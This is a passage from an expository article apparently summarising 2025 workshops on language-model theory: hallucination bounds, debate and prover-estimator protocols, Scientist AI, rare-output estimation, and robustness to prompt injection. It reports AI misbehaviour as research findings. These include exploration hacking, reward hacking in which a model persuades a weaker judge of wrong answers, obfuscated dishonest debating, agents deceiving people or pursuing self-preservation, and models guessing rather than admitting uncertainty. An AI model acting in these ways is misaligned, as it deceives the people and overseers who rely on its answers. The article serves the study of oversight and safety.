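Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data don't include that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of new birthday statements will be about people missing from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to such statements. It has no information about these people's birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

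Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2, m = 364, a billion examples and δ = 0, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 ≈ 0.19. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about 20% in this case, so the bound can't be much higher.

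δ is the gap between the total probability a model gives to its more confident answers and how often those answers occur in real text. Ordinary training tends to make δ small because, if the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the cross-entropy loss.

The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. Article titles usually appear many times online, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes about things that follow rules, such as counting letters. DeepSeek's V3 said there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but R1 could spell the word out and count one. Reasoning can fix that kind of error, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday.

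Hallucination isn't inevitable either, because a model can decline to answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame this guessing on how developers test models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

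They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − 9(1 − q). This is positive only if q is above 0.9, so below that the model does better by abstaining. They want this scoring in the main benchmarks, since one more specialized test of hallucination wouldn't change what developers compete on.

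Tests of reasoning models give some support to this diagnosis. A 2025 study across 20 datasets found that training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026). That average comes from only two pairs of models, but a decline makes sense if the training rewards only right answers.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the explanation and blames the transformer's design. In its experiments, an external "oracle" decided when a model could answer, and no false answers got through. This shows that a good enough filter works, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' point that a system wouldn't hallucinate if it answered from a question-and-answer database and otherwise said "I don't know". The experiments don't show that the transformer is at fault, and Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to any design.

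Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination, but don't measure them separately. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points this out and proposes to separate the two by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading reached a wider audience in April 2026, when Nature published it as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

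### Using AI to describe AI

On the same day as Vempala's talk, Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley spoke about automating interpretability. Even a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 neurons, too many for people to examine one by one. Transluce, a nonprofit that Steinhardt co-founded, uses LLMs to examine them. One model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another model uses only that description to predict where the neuron will activate in other passages. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the description.

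Transluce used its neuron descriptions to investigate why Llama often says that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The descriptions pointed to neurons associated with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Switching those neurons off made the correct answer more likely. This test was needed because a description can predict when a neuron activates without showing that the neuron affects the answer.

### One long chain or many short ones

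The second spring workshop opened on March 31 with talks by Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind on reasoning and Aviral Kumar of Carnegie Mellon on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Barak had already spoken in February about using test-time compute for safety. Some models now let users choose how much of it to use. In 2026, Simon Willison asked DeepSeek's V4 Flash to draw a pelican on a bicycle and got a much better picture after raising its reasoning level to high.

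A developer can spend test-time compute on one long chain of thought or on many short ones followed by a vote. Mirtaheri and colleagues looked for a task where the choice makes a large difference. Their model receives a list of links that form two separate, identical networks, along with a starting point and two possible targets. It must identify the one target that is connected to the starting point.

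One long chain is enough for this task, as it is for ordinary connectivity. But if TC⁰ doesn't contain L, a majority vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains does barely better than random guessing. A TC⁰ circuit can take a majority vote, so voting adds no power to the short chains.

This proves that the number of short chains must grow faster than any polynomial. The exponential gap in the paper's title comes from a simplified model, in which a chain can only look up the neighbors of points it has already found. The network in this model has d sections in a row, each with a short route of l steps and a long one of 2l, which a chain can't distinguish in advance. With slightly more than 2ld lookups, a chain almost always succeeds when d is large. With slightly fewer than 1.5ld, its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as d grows, so a vote needs exponentially many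 chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues haven't proved that real transformers face the same restriction.

Their experiments suggest that small ones do. They used different kinds of chain to train four-layer transformers on networks that also had dead ends. On networks with five sections, a model trained to write out a full search, including wrong turns, found a valid path every time, while a model trained on shortest paths scored 0.0%. Across networks of different sizes, the shortest-path model's accuracy followed the odds of guessing right at every fork. Those odds are 1 in 768 for five sections, so matching one long chain would take hundreds of short ones. Three existing 32-billion-parameter models also did little better than chance until they could use about a thousand tokens.

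The team also reproduced, on a small scale, the way R1's reasoning grew longer. They repeatedly retrained a model, first trained on fairly short paths through three sections, on its own correct chains. Some of these chains included backtracking, which the original training examples never had. After four rounds, the model's accuracy had risen from 21% to 92%. Its chains had also become longer, because training on successes favored the easier strategy, which took more steps.

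Once the chains were long enough, extra samples for voting became a better use of computation than longer chains, which is consistent with R1-Zero's jump from 71.0% to 86.7%. Jason Lee, who spoke at the workshop on learning compositional functions, later published a related result about training data with Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. For a task that chains k steps together, a broad class of learning methods needs data or computation exponential in k if every example is hard, but a transformer can learn the task in polynomial time if the data also includes easier examples.

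### What a checker of partial answers saves

Botta and colleagues studied another use of test-time compute, in which a checker examines an answer while the model is still writing it. Two of them, Yuchen Li and Andrej Risteski, did part of the work while visiting the institute, possibly for the autumn program on generalization.

Their simplest example is a model that writes zeros and ones at random when the only acceptable answer is D zeros. Without help, a program has to generate whole strings until one is right, which takes 2^D · D calls to the model on average. A checker that tells whether a partial string can still be completed correctly lets the program reject each wrong digit immediately, so it needs only 2D calls. For 20 digits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

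Such a checker may be hard to build. Botta and colleagues prove that some answers are NP-hard to generate even though a finished answer is easy to check. In those cases, a perfect checker of partial answers would itself have to solve an NP-hard problem. Checking each token can also distort the model's probabilities. Suppose a model writes three random binary digits and any string with at least one zero is acceptable. All seven acceptable strings should be equally likely, but the checker forces a zero only after "11", so "110" comes up a quarter of the time, twice as often as any other string. This distortion is a problem for a user who wants a fair sample, though not for one who just wants a working proof.

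In practice the savings were much smaller. The team trained a simple checker on a model's internal activations and had the program erase the last few tokens whenever the checker detected a mistake. On 10,000 unusual bracket-matching problems, this reduced errors from about 240 to 179. They also had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, write tests for a short Python function. With the checker, 71.4% of the requested tests were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for the best setting without one. That gain is modest, given that the 66.0% figure has a standard error of about 4 points. A hand-written checker that made no mistakes reached only 71.9%, so a better checker would hardly have helped, and the main limit was probably CodeLlama.

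## April 2025: the workshop on safety guarantees

The third spring workshop, Safety-Guaranteed LLMs, was about AI systems whose work may be too long or too difficult for anyone to check. The checkers in Botta and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, only had to spot mistakes in fairly short answers. IVADO called the week's flavor "futuristic". The organizers wanted to know how a superintelligent model, one far more capable than people, could stay safe and aligned. A safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that, under stated assumptions, a system's chance of harmful behavior stays below some bound.

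The speakers came from universities, AI companies, government bodies and nonprofits. Ethan Perez of Anthropic spoke about monitoring models that their developers don't trust. Siva Reddy and Gauthier Gidel spoke about jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Michael Cohen of UC Berkeley assessed the risk of human extinction from advanced AI agents. On Tuesday, after Bengio's public lecture, Reddy moderated a panel with Bengio, Roger Grosse, Dawn Song of UC Berkeley and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to IVADO, members of the public interrupted one talk that week to demand a complete stop to AI development.

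Grosse had opened the workshop with "Simulating Counterfactual Training". The question is how a model would have behaved if trained differently, for example without a certain group of documents. Retraining a large model to find out is usually too expensive, so researchers look for ways to estimate the answer. Good estimates would help with the safety cases Grosse had called for in the autumn, which require evidence about how training data shapes a model's motives. But researchers can fully check an estimate only by retraining the model.

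### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and Georgios Piliouras of the Singapore University of Technology and Design spoke about debate, a method that Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person or a weaker AI decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that let people judge AI work too long or difficult for them to check unaided.

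The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, the second disputes a single step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

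Real debaters don't play perfectly. In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Irving described how Beth Barnes, at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen them. Dishonest debaters could win with what researchers call obfuscated arguments, which are complicated arguments whose flaw neither side could find. The honest debater could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the other would reply that a real mistake could be pointed out.

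A standard example uses a number N that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that N isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors up to √N into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of those ten claims is false, and the honest debater can only guess which one to attack. Each further round divides the chosen range into ten again, so after six rounds the chance of guessing right every time is one in a million. If any guess is wrong, the judge ends up looking at a true claim and rewards the dishonest debater.

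### What the prover-estimator protocol proves

In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, Irving and Piliouras published rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right, and the next round starts from that subclaim.

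In the example, Bob can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and the claim that N is prime no chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. The range she picks probably doesn't contain it, so Bob's 90% is too low by only 10 points. Her reward is proportional to that error. If she divides the range into ten again, Bob spreads his remaining 10% of doubt over the ten new claims, and his error falls to about one point.

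The rules also have to protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. In each round before the last, the scoring compares Bob's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by his answers about its parts. In the last round, it compares his probability with a human judgment. Alice gains if she named the direction of the error correctly and loses if she didn't. The stakes grow each round, so when Bob's earlier lies conflict with a true answer, she gains more than she has lost.

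This protection requires Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. In a proof that needs all q of its steps, ρ can be as large as q.

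For a debate with d levels of subclaims, the theorem gives two bounds on Alice's expected reward:

honest Alice, with a stable argument and subclaims she can answer: at least 1/ρ^(d+1)

any Alice: at most (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The error term η shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Only the first bound depends on stability. Without stability, the protocol may reject a true answer, but a strong enough Bob can still make lying unprofitable.

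That Bob might have to be very large. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice earns at least 1/4,096. η must be below 0.3/4,096, or about 0.00007, for an Alice who is right on 70% of questions to earn less than that. The bound on Bob's size grows with 1/η², so this requirement alone contributes a factor of nearly 200 million. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. Bob might be much smaller than this upper bound. But the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

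The main theorem in the June 2025 version was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision has the corrected result given here.

### What a guarantee from debate still needs

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the protocol for the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that it was impressive technical work but shouldn't change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments, because it doesn't solve the examples that had first raised the problem. Barnes had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but this protocol can reject both. The protocol's stability requirement also excludes arguments in which small errors add up, such as long proofs. Irving agreed that the problem remained open and wanted more experiments with people.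 In the 2026 interview, Irving still thought there was no good solution and that nobody could yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any form of scalable oversight would work at scale.

Even a perfect protocol would be only part of a guarantee. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list four things that a developer would have to show:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
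- Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low after release.
- The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The first could fail if a model deliberately avoids good strategies so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and nobody knows how to rule it out. The second assumes that human judgments are reliable enough on the small questions at the end of each debate. If people are consistently biased, training will reward answers that exploit the bias. The fourth restricts where a developer could use the system. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI researcher in a sealed data center that works for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a report and is then reset. A few bad reports might be tolerable there, but even one bad action might not be if the system were running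 a power grid.

Experiments with simpler forms of debate have had some success. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, because the critic had otherwise learned to win almost every time by writing more.

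Debate also seems to help people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single AI didn't help. When AI models were the judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Guessing would get 50%, so 57.6% is far from the reliable human judgment that a guarantee depends on.

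Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with the prover-estimator protocol itself. Instead of learning to argue truthfully, the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. The result is weak evidence about large models, since theirs had only a billion parameters. They also trained the estimator to match the true answers, rather than to minimize the prover's reward as the protocol requires.

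### Scientist AI

Debate is meant to make a capable agent honest, while Bengio's lecture proposed building a system that isn't an agent. IVADO's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the lecture's abstract, refers to experiments in which AI agents have deceived people or pursued goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, would explain what it observes instead of acting to imitate or please people.

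It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference system uses them to answer questions. Both keep track of how uncertain they are. In Bayesian terms, the answer to a question about harm is an average over theories:

P(harm | data) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | theory)

Suppose two theories fit the data. One has a 90% chance of being right and predicts that an action is harmless. The other has a 10% chance and predicts harm half the time. A system that used only the more likely theory would approve the action, but the weighted average of both predictions gives a 5% chance of harm, which may be far too high. Such an average is hard to compute for realistic problems, because exact Bayesian inference is intractable in general and nobody can list all the theories. Nikolay Malkin of the University of Edinburgh spoke at the workshop about amortized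 inference, which trains a network to give approximate answers directly. A guarantee would then also need a bound on the network's errors. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether results like those for prover-estimator debate could extend to Bayesian methods such as Bengio's.

Scientist AI may also come too late, because companies are already building agents. Bengio proposes using it as a guardrail on agents that others build despite the risks. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough. Companies could keep their agents, but Scientist AI would have to be ready in time and model the world well enough to predict the effects of a very capable agent's actions.

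People could also turn Scientist AI into an agent. A simple program could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and ask again. The model would have no goals of its own, but the whole system would pursue the user's. So even if Bengio's design works, its safety will depend partly on who can use it and for what. Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

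### Outputs too rare to sample

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who gave the workshop's last talk, wants to estimate how often a model would do something harmful across all the inputs it might receive, whereas a guardrail has to estimate the chance of harm from one action. If the model does harm on one input in a billion, a million tests will probably miss it, but a widely used model may receive billions of requests. An attacker could also search for the inputs that cause it.

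In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether one can estimate the probability of a rare output without observing it. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of English words or Python code. For each pairing of a model with a type of input, they chose 256 tokens that the model ranked first for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs (2³²). Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times (2¹⁶).

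One family of methods, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common in the samples and then corrects for the increase. If a method makes the triggering inputs 100,000 times as common and the event then appears in 1% of samples, the true rate is 1% divided by 100,000, or one in ten million.

The other family of methods uses the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each input. The best of these methods splits the final list into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input. This turns 2¹⁶ real inputs into 2³² combinations, and the method counts how many would lead to the rare token.

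Importance sampling did best, combining activations came second, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are nevertheless more interested in using activations, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, which is practically impossible for some models. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but it's easy to estimate that a random input has about a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it. If a model's harmful behavior had a trigger that was just as hard to find, only a method based on how the model works could detect the risk. Developers might also be able to train a model to lower the estimate without first finding a bad input.

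These estimates aren't guarantees yet. Combining activations assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. They also point out that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice.

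Their own method also works with activations, but reaches the rare event in stages. If each of nine stages keeps the one-tenth of cases closest to the event, the last stage represents one case in a billion. This method was more accurate than combining activations for the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate for the two-layer model. When the scoring heavily penalized underestimates, the older method could still do better, because its errors were on the cautious side. These results concern small models and single tokens, and a developer could simply block a single token. The harm people worry about, such as an agent carrying out a dangerous plan, takes many steps and is much harder to define.

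### More computation against attacks

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI as well as Harvard, presented a method that developers can already use. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), which Barak co-wrote, tests whether reasoning models resist attacks better when they have more test-time compute. The experiments used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, with no extra training against the attacks. In one test, a model had to answer a question from a web page that also contained instructions meant to mislead it. On this and other tasks with clear rules, more reasoning made attacks less successful, in many cases bringing the success rate close to zero. A little extra reasoning sometimes made attacks more successful, perhaps because following the attacker's instructions also took some computation.

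More reasoning didn't reliably help when the rules were unclear. For some requests that might lead to misuse, even human graders disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules, and attackers kept finding loopholes. Barak and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may decide more carefully with extra time but can't repair a badly written law. Extra computation helps the model apply rules to unfamiliar cases, but the rules must already be clear, and the model must know them and be able to tell its instructions from the other text it reads.

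Later studies found further limits. Smaller open models can benefit too, but *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the gain depends on the setting and can turn into a loss. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so it can't replace safety training. These results concern attacks from outside. If a model itself had harmful aims, more time to reason could help it pursue them. Developers can't fully rely on a separate filter either, because Goldwasser and colleagues have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter with much less computing power than the model can catch every harmful request.

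### What followed

IVADO continued with a semester in autumn 2025 called Autonomous LLM Agents: Risks and Scientific Challenges. Irving and Daniel Murfet, who also spoke at the workshop, later helped found Resolution, an organization that studies how to align superintelligence. It is investing heavily in theory, which Irving thinks AI companies hardly work on.

Irving also expects that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. Companies racing each other would struggle to adopt them, but even a little government pressure might be enough to change that. The Simons Institute held a workshop on AI governance in April 2026.
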